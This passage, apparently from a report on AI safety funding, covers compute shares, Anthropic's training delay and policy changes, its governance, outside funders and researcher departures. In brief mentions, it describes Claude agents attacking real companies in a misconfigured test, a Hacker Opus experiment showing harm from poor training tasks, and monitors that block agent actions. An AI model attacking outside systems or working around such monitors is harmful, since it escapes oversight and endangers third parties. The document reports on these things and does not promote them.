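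How long people stay also matters. According to Axios, the product engineers could return to their old jobs once their teams met certain security criteria. Temporary moves suit work that engineers can finish, such as fixing a list of security flaws. Research on supervising superintelligence has no such end point, and OpenAI gave its own team four years. In describing the November moves, Mathur mentions no return date and no promise that the staff will stay.

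### What the 6% and 12% measure

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures for the compute it spends on safety. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported for Bloomberg that between 6 and 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. This sounds like a range for one activity. The figures come from the same post that estimated Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development (R&D), and fuller reports show that they are shares of two different totals:

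- About 6% of the compute used for AI R&D went to safety work.
- Within the part of that R&D that AI agents drove, the share was about 12%.

Mint reports that both figures cover a single week, from 13 to 20 July. Suppose Anthropic used 100 units of compute for AI R&D that week and agents drove 20 of them. Safety work would get 6 units in all, including 2.4 of the agents' 20 units, or 12%, and 3.6 of the other 80, or 4.5%. Safety work therefore got a larger share of the agents' compute than of the rest, and the 12% is not an upper estimate for the company as a whole.

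Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of the work Anthropic counted, so "safety monitoring" is also the wrong name for it. Anthropic reported on its monitoring separately. A monitor checks every action its research and engineering agents propose before they carry it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions.

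Monitoring can stop an agent from attacking a website without making the model less inclined to try, while alignment research aims to change that inclination or find out whether it exists. The cost of monitoring, unlike that of alignment research, grows with the number of agents a company runs. Doubling that number requires roughly twice as much monitoring, even if the company learns nothing new about controlling the agents. The two can help each other, since blocked actions give researchers real cases to study, but a company could spend heavily on monitoring and very little on alignment research.

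Neither percentage is a share of Anthropic's total compute, which also has to serve customers. If AI R&D used half of that total, the 6% would be 3% of the total. People who knew OpenAI's Superalignment team put its share at 1 to 2% of OpenAI's compute. But Anthropic's figure includes tests of models it is about to sell, so the comparison does not show that Anthropic devotes more of its compute to long-term research than OpenAI did.

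The 6% may also be too low. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Business Today adds that, according to the company, some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. An interpretability team, for instance, might need several experienced researchers but only a small model, so its share of the budget would be much larger than its share of compute.

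Still, Anthropic's figures are easier to use than OpenAI's 2023 promise, because they specify the total being divided and the date of measurement. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators track such measurements, and says it will publish them regularly. If it keeps the same definitions, outsiders could see whether the share rose after the staff moves in the autumn. One week in July cannot show a trend, and Anthropic could lower the share at any time because it has not promised a minimum.

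### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI.

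Much of the work for those weeks is on security. Mathur describes highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models and says the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company is also replacing outside software with its own. These measures make a model harder to steal, whatever its goals are.

Other parts of the work are closer to alignment. Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and its reinforcement learning tasks. Its Hacker Opus experiment had shown the harm that poor tasks can do. Before using a major new algorithm in training, the company now also assesses whether the algorithm would make models less safe or harder to monitor. This check is most valuable before pretraining, because dropping the algorithm afterwards would mean giving up an expensive model.

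Critics doubt that a six-week delay is much of a sacrifice. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's closest US rival, or roughly 12 to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese company.

The delay looks smaller when compared with Anthropic's pace of progress. METR estimated in the autumn that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. If that pace held for a year but all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks would still bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the earlier rate. This overstates the delay's effect, because Anthropic postponed only the pretraining of one model and could keep improving its existing ones.

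In a September essay, Amodei gave the acceleration of AI development as his first reason for slowing down. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors was driving this acceleration, including at Anthropic. METR's comparison shows how much faster the field was moving by then, but it mostly covers the months before the essay, so it cannot show whether Anthropic has slowed since.

Outsiders also cannot easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its standard has been met. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those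 weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably lead a whistleblower to come forward.

The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its stock market listing, provides some better evidence that the delay is real. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Companies face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic rescheduled something. Anthropic said in the prospectus that the purpose was to protect against the theft of weights. By the end of November, Amodei was citing the quality of alignment as a second main reason.

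Anthropic has also held back finished models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays" to internal and external launches. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after his September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing. Customers have therefore noticed little of the slowdown so far.

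After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, staff will wait 14 days before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. They can use it for security, alignment and other safety work as soon as the company has cleared it for internal use. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

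The delay gives alignment researchers a head start with each new model, which both groups would otherwise get at the same time. Two weeks is enough for experiments like the one in which Anthropic's agents worked for five days on weak-to-strong generalization, but it is short for anything that needs new theory or careful human judgement. Amodei wants a law that would impose a delay of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company, about four to six times as long as Anthropic's. He called Anthropic's delay an experiment and said it could get longer.

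The exemption will be difficult to enforce. A better method for training on flawed labels, for example, might make a model both more honest and more capable. Anthropic will have to decide whether each project qualifies, and outsiders will have to trust those decisions unless embedded evaluators can see them.

### The promise Anthropic gave up

Anthropic chose to wait in both cases, but its Responsible Scaling Policy used to make some delays compulsory. The policy sets safety levels for models according to how dangerous their abilities are, and each level requires certain safeguards. Under the version in force in early 2025, if Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place immediately, it had to take temporary measures such as weakening the model or postponing its release.

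The policy faced a small test that February. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. The model was about to launch, competitors were preparing theirs, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful because of market pressure.

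Version 3 of the policy dropped the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot show that the risk is acceptable. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the result could be "a world that is less safe" (quoted by Futurism). The new policy still provides for delay when Anthropic is ahead, until it either has a strong argument that the risk is contained or no longer has a lead.

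This reasoning is sound if a pause would only put a more reckless company in front. However, a commitment to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company's business, which is usually when competitors are close. If the commitment applies only when Anthropic has a lead, it no longer applies when it is most useful. This condition also weakens the race to the top, which relies on Anthropic showing that a company can keep a promise even when doing so is bad for business. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had cited their competitors as the reason. The index does not show which company influenced which.

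The change may matter soon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. Outsiders could have asked what a fixed commitment now obliged the company to do, but under version 3 more depends on how Anthropic judges the risk and its lead.

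In October, Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, listed the policy change among nine criticisms of Anthropic. Others were the company's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its spending on faster AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. He also criticised a letter to Congress that attributed Claude's attacks on real companies mainly to a misconfigured test, a claim Anthropic later withdrew.

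Mowshowitz reproduced and summarised Amodei's long reply. Amodei said the compute deals and similar decisions were ordinary business and came before his call for a slowdown. He defended the policy change as necessary flexibility. He accepted that the company could have handled the letter and the bill better, and took responsibility for them.

Amodei also listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political support. The company had its first Mythos-class models, which have strong hacking skills, in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards. Until then, it offered them only to a limited group of partners for defence. Amodei thought the delay probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, also highlights Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese government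 control. Its filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that competitors use them as a selling point against it.

These sacrifices are real, and they make it hard to dismiss Anthropic's concern for safety as marketing. Mowshowitz also gives the company credit for them, although he thinks other pressures forced it to act in several cases. But nearly all of them concern misuse, national security or regulation. They show that Anthropic will give up revenue to keep a dangerous tool away from the wrong people. Research on systems that don't exist yet involves no launch to postpone or customer to turn away, so these sacrifices are much weaker evidence that Anthropic would keep paying for it.

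### Who can overrule a costly decision

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. Its market value was $2 trillion on the first day of trading and fell to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. Unlike shareholders in most listed companies, Anthropic's have almost no power to replace its directors if safety decisions reduce profits.

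Fortune described the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders own a holding company with one special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

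If Amodei extended the training delay to six months and the share price halved, public shareholders could sell, complain or go to court, but they could not elect a new majority of directors. The board could overrule or dismiss him, but trustees with no direct financial stake in the share price would have chosen most of its members. A safety decision that costs a lot of money is therefore better protected at Anthropic than at an ordinary listed company.

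Under the same arrangement, shareholders would be just as powerless to stop Amodei from ending a delay before the alignment work was ready. The trust could choose directors who would insist on waiting, but the voting rules don't require it to. Without a new law, the decision rests with a small group of people, much as it did at OpenAI.

Formal authority may not be enough. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, but pressure from staff and Microsoft brought him back. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they replaced a popular chief executive over safety. Staff whose wealth is in the company's shares would have a personal reason to resist a long pause, and because the shares now trade publicly, they could see each day how much the pause was costing them.

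Going public makes Anthropic accountable in one new way, because it must tell investors about anything that could seriously affect its business. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could reduce revenue and let competitors move ahead. This warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company misled them about its priorities.

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay, Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45, according to WPXI. The rise doesn't measure what investors thought of the delay, because they had been able to read about it since October and because the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close that day, which obliged index funds to buy it.

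## Money from governments, foundations and investors

At OpenAI and Anthropic, a few executives decide how much to spend on controlling superintelligence, and they can change their minds. Other funders have tried to support the research outside the companies. Their commitments have grown from a $10 million programme in December 2023 to a single grant of $160 million in 2026.

### The Superalignment team's grants

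OpenAI launched the first of these programmes, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, in the same month that its Superalignment team published its paper on weak-to-strong generalization. The programme offered $10 million for outside research on aligning superhuman systems. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could get between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs.

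OpenAI wanted to attract newcomers to alignment research. Its Fast Grants required no earlier experience in the field, and it promised applicants an answer within four weeks of the deadline, according to *Super alignment Fast Grants*, a University of Nairobi notice for its researchers. The notice also names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as OpenAI's partner. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt's organisation, Schmidt Futures. If so, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million.

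The results of the grants are hard to trace. OpenAI closed the team five months after launching them, before any of the one-year fellowships could have ended, so the team could not build on the fellows' findings. Still, a grant is more secure than an internal budget because executives can't easily take back money they have already paid to a university.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, launched a larger programme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. It started with over £15 million and reached £27 million as more partners joined, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other partners included Canadian and Australian government bodies, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic supplied compute,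 according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and DIGIT valued the cloud credits on offer at up to £5 million.

More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Many of the projects come from fields that frontier companies rarely hire from. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how an AI system's behaviour is affected by the rules around it and by what it is allowed to remember. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. The behaviour of the Stanford version follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to predict. The project will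 test whether this holds at a useful scale.

These grants are too recent to have produced much. The institute planned a second round for summer 2026, but by August a similar programme was unlikely that year, according to a notice on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*. The notice gave no reason. One factor may have been that Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and other members of the team that ran the programme left in 2026 to start a nonprofit.

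In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, but much of it may go to testing models, the institute's best-known work. Collins (2026) reported in *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* that the wider package of about £600 million was mostly for defence against health and security threats, with the largest part going to biosecurity.

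### LawZero

Canada and Germany have put more money into a single organisation, the Montreal nonprofit LawZero. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of deep learning, founded it in June 2025. It began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reported that Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months.

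LawZero is developing what it calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. One planned use is to supervise AI agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and block it if

P(harm | action, context) > threshold

With a threshold of 1%, an action with an estimated 3% chance of harm would not go ahead. The UK institute, which also funds the project, describes a design in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. Training discourages the checking component from acting like an agent, to reduce the risk of hidden aims.

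The guard is useful only if its probabilities are accurate. People can check its estimates against outcomes in ordinary cases, but not in cases too complicated for them to judge. LawZero's method therefore lacks correct answers to check against, as the other methods do, though a system without goals would have no reason to distort its estimates.

In February 2026 the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to back LawZero, which wanted to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding, with C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany (TVN24, *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*). The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and LawZero's own computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero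 still describes Scientist AI as under development, so outsiders cannot yet compare it with current models.

The ministers' reasons were partly industrial. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity", and Germany's digital minister mentioned technological sovereignty. At the launch of the Alignment Project, the UK government said that solving alignment would remove a barrier to AI adoption and maintain Britain's competitive edge. Such motives can sustain funding for longer than concern about superintelligence alone would, but they could also push LawZero towards building a national rival to American models. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* notes that LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to protect itself from market and government pressures, but two governments have now promised it far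 more than its first donors gave.

### Coefficient Giving and the $160 million grant

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed slightly more than in all of 2025.

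These totals include security and fieldbuilding (training people and building organisations). According to MATS's fellowship advertisement, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, Coefficient's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, somewhat over 40% of that year's total. Technical safety also covers more than superintelligence. In 2026, for example, Coefficient renewed its support, with $68 million over three years, for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress.

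The clearest investment in superintelligence control is Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, the nonprofit that Irving started with colleagues from the UK institute and from Timaeus, a research group that studies how networks learn. It is Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is the base and $52 million depends on hiring success and compute needs. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

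Irving also co-wrote the original debate proposal and the later prover-estimator version, and Resolution intends to continue that kind of work. In its launch announcement, Resolution argues that companies' alignment methods are mostly reactive, so they can work without anyone knowing when they will fail. It wants reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence. One example is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training time and data. Theorists have such proofs for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution therefore plans to prove results under simplifying assumptions about training, then change actual training to fit those assumptions more closely.

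It also hopes that theory will help automate the research, because a proof can rule out more mistakes than an experiment can. But a proof about a simplified system may not hold for the real one, and the founders say that all their approaches could fail. They also accept Bowkis and colleagues' main argument that some errors in automated alignment research will be very hard to catch.

Coefficient now decides on grants quickly. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation. A $10 million grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, took 12 days. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. This process suits a funder that expects transformative AI within a few years, though it leaves fewer people to catch a bad decision. Coefficient says that staff time is the main limit on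 its work, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

The field also depends heavily on this one funder. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest based partly on guesses, lists about $1.8 billion in expected grants for the year, more than half of it from Coefficient. Resolution has no other funder yet, while the research nonprofit FAR.AI had commitments of over $30 million from several donors, including Coefficient, in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

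### Safe Superintelligence

Investors have put far more into Safe Superintelligence (SSI) than any of these funders has put into a nonprofit. Ilya Sutskever founded the company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. SSI says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It planned to sell nothing until it had built one, so product deadlines could not take people or compute away from safety research, as Jan Leike said they had at OpenAI.

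SSI raised $1 billion in 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion. A $2 billion round in 2025 increased its valuation more than sixfold, although it had no product or stated business model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*. Nvidia later invested $5 billion, bringing SSI's total funding to $8 billion, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, which cites The Economist. SSI first relied mainly on Google's chips, and in July 2026 it also gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

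One of the three founders has left. Gross went to Meta in the summer of 2025, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

SSI is not known to have published any alignment research, and The Decoder cites a report that even investors had seen little of its work. Secrecy protects its ideas from competitors, but it also prevents other companies from using or checking its safety methods. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the $8 billion pays for safety. SSI says it advances capabilities as fast as it can while keeping safety ahead, so much of the money probably goes to capabilities research.

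SSI may also be changing its plan to sell nothing. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company might soon present a product. According to Gilad's *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (2026), a Hebrew report in the same newspaper, the product is expected to overcome the memory limits of existing models and adapt to each user in real time. That sounds like a commercial assistant, and if SSI sells one, it will have customers and release dates long before it has a superintelligence.

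OpenAI made a similar change earlier. Fortune's (2024) report on SSI's launch noted that OpenAI began as a nonprofit research lab and then turned to commerce, in Sam Altman's words "to pay the bills" for its computing. A company with no products faces no pressure from customers, but investors who paid billions of dollars still expect a return, and a more capable model is the most obvious way to provide one.

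### Promised shares in AI companies

The largest potential source of money is the value of the AI companies themselves. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked safety funding to the companies' IPOs in September, two months before Anthropic listed its shares. Very little of this wealth has a fixed purpose so far.

| Source | Size | Amount announced for alignment research |
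|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | About $1 billion in planned grants for 2026, across all causes | None; an outside estimate puts AI safety at $250 million |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price | None |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares, worth about $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion | None |
| Anthropic's employees | Depends on what each person gives; the company matches some gifts by up to 3 to 1 | None |

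The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, funds AI safety through a programme called AI Resilience, run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. Alignment research may get much less than the funder bulletin's estimate of $250 million, because the programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. The foundation also funds causes unrelated to alignment. In October it gave $50 million to 163 American community groups, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026).

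Anthropic's co-founders have pledged more than a hundred times as much as the OpenAI Foundation planned to give in 2026, but their pledge is voluntary and revocable, according to a company filing reported by Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The $80 billion estimate used the last private share price. A month later, the listing price raised it to $112 billion, and Canelakes (2026) warned in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the value of all the giving depends on the share price. By the end of November, Anthropic's value had fallen from $1.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion, reducing the value of the pledge by about $15 billion.

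Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for part of the money. Anthropic has said little about what its Public Benefit Fund will support. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that the only example it gave was the effect of AI on workers.

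Even so, a small part of these pledges would change the field. One per cent of the founders' pledge is $1.12 billion, about what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. Coefficient says it is enlarging the field now partly so that organisations are ready for new donors. If the money arrives, a shortage of experienced staff may limit the field more than a shortage of funding. Resolution acknowledges that it could worsen the staff shortage by recruiting people who might otherwise found their own organisations.

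### How much compute the money buys

Suppose renting one AI chip costs $2.50 an hour. The true price depends on the chip and the contract, and at $5 an hour every result would halve. At $2.50, $10 million buys 4 million chip-hours, enough to run 457 chips for a year:

4,000,000 / (24 × 365) ≈ 457

Altman said in July 2025 that OpenAI would have well over a million chips online by the end of that year, so one million chips is a cautious assumption for a frontier company in late 2026. The last column shows how long that many chips would take to use the same number of chip-hours.

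| Funding, if all of it went on chips | Chips for a year | Time on a million-chip fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants, $10 million | 457 | 4 hours |
| Alignment Project, £27 million (about $36 million) | About 1,640 | 14 hours |
| Resolution, $160 million | About 7,300 | Under 3 days |
| Coefficient in 2026, $1 billion | About 45,700 | 17 days |
| Safe Superintelligence, $8 billion | About 365,000 | 133 days |

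Nonprofits spend much of their money on salaries, so they get even less compute than this. A frontier company could provide more by reallocating a small share of its own compute. Renting 1% of a million-chip fleet for a year would cost about $219 million, more than Resolution's grant. Renting 5 to 10% of such a fleet, the share Mark Chen said OpenAI had moved to safety work, would cost $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion a year.

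But good alignment research doesn't always need many chips. Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong experiment cost $18,000, so $10 million would pay for more than 500 like it. Resolution plans to run small and medium-sized experiments and to use AI models heavily for mathematical reasoning, and it has ruled out large training runs.

### Access to the newest models

Money alone does not give an outside group access to a company's unreleased models. Resolution expects companies to keep their strongest models from the public for long periods, and to refuse access to groups without expensive security. A company willing to grant access may still need someone else's permission. Anthropic's own safety staff get a 14-day head start with each new model, while most outsiders have to wait for its release. Embedded evaluators have more access, but their job is to inspect the company rather than pursue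 their own research programmes.

Geoffrey Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that research requiring full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the internals of the most capable models is easiest to do inside a company. Google DeepMind's experiment with debate during training was research of this kind. Outsiders could have repeated Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment on the small models, but only Anthropic could check whether the gains carried over to its production training.

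Irving once thought that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside companies, but he now calls that a mistake. He argues that company researchers do the work their access makes easy, then come to see it as the important part of the field. Outside groups can study approaches that no product team has asked for, and theory suits them especially well because it needs little access to models. They can also check company results that come from small open models, such as the work by Chen and colleagues on ten alignment failures. A replication adds little to a company's products, but it helps everyone else decide whether to trust the original finding.

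Independence from AI companies matters most when the research results are bad. Resolution considered joining a company but decided against it because it might "need to yell" if it found only obstacles to alignment. A company researcher who concluded that nobody should train the next model would have to persuade the people whose business depends on training it.

### When companies pay their critics

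Company money can weaken that independence. A researcher who hopes for another grant has a reason to choose questions that won't embarrass the donor, even if the donor never asks for anything. The Alignment Project reduces this risk by pooling money from many partners and leaving the assessment to expert reviewers and a moderation board. It still has close links to the people it funds and to the companies its parent institute tests. At the launch, its advisory board included Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, and Bengio, whose LawZero later received one of its grants. These links do not show that anyone influenced a decision. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field with so few senior experts, but the programme needs clear rules about who steps aside.

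Gifts of model access also make researchers dependent on AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic offered Britain's new biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits probably cost a company less than their face value, and they give researchers a reason to build their work around that company's products. For alignment research, credits also cannot replace the internal access that Irving describes.

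Gifts of company shares create a conflict of interest even when donors don't interfere with grantees' work. If a nonprofit funded by gifts of Anthropic shares finds convincing evidence that the company should stop training for a year, the shares may fall, leaving the donors with less to give. Donors could avoid much of this problem by selling their shares early, as far as the rules allow, and putting the cash into an independent fund before the research begins. The nonprofit's budget would then no longer depend on the company it studies.

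## Why researchers join, stay in or leave the companies

Coefficient Giving says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, so outside groups now compete with the frontier companies mainly for staff. The companies can offer high pay, shares, large amounts of compute and access to models that nobody outside the company can study.

### What the companies offer

Celia Ford compares professors' pay with Anthropic's in Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, a June 2026 issue of the newsletter Transformer. Median salaries for US professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much.

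Alignment teams mostly want machine learning researchers, but Ford gives no pay figure for them. Chen and colleagues paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour for their ideas, or $300,000 over a 2,000-hour working year, though short jobs often pay more per hour than permanent ones.

Employees' shares can be worth far more than their salaries. Anthropic's stock market listing made many of its employees millionaires and some of them billionaires, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Shares vest over time, meaning that employees earn them by staying. At Anthropic nothing vests in the first six months, so Jacob Coxon, who resigned after four, left with none. Employees may have less financial reason to stay from spring 2027, when many Anthropic staff can first sell most of their shares. Someone who has sold enough to live on can afford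 to work for a nonprofit.

Ford thinks access may be even more tempting than money. She cites Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI in June 2026 as head of strategic futures. He argued that nobody can see the newest developments without "going in", and that decisions made inside the companies matter more than most people realise. Alignment researchers also have a practical reason to join, since some of their experiments need a frontier model's internals or a very large training run. But a job at a company does not guarantee the compute for such experiments, as the Superalignment team found.

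Every expert a company hires is one fewer for universities and nonprofits. Ford also worries that researchers who hope to join a company have a reason to soften their criticism of it. She concedes that academics have bad incentives too, and that company staff have criticised their employers surprisingly freely.

### Why some people leave

Many people who leave one company go to another, so their experience stays in the industry. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic only in May 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that Andrea Vallone joined that team, under Jan Leike, after three years at OpenAI.

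People who publicly explain why they left give a range of reasons, few of which concern the research budget. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, quit in 2024 because he had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI" (quoted by Salib). Such distrust seems to be common. In October 2026, New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a Chinese commentary on the interviews, 不懂经 (2026) observes that they had known about the risks from the start, and that some had joined because of them. They later lost confidence in the people in charge, though a few left for other reasons, such as opposition to military work.

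Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years and gave constraints on publishing as one of his reasons, according to the newsletter Obsolete. He also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril." He suggested that it had become hard to ensure that the company's principles guided its actions, according to WSFL's *AI safety shake-up*. He planned to write and study poetry.

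Coxon objected to the race itself, so giving Anthropic's alignment teams more chips would probably not have kept him. He had spent three years on pretraining, which is capabilities work, not safety work. In September 2026 he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as quoted in Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). But he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He feared that competitive pressure would lead companies to cut corners later, when models might be directing much of the research.

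David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI, blamed its culture. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" (quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). As far as he knew, none of his colleagues there had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

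According to Mowshowitz, Robinson isn't especially worried about extinction, so the discontent isn't limited to people who are. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". Robinson also said in an interview that alignment is a science problem, and that companies have failed to solve it because they don't know how, not because they lack resources. If he is right, a larger budget would help only to the extent that it produced new ideas.

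### What employees risk by speaking

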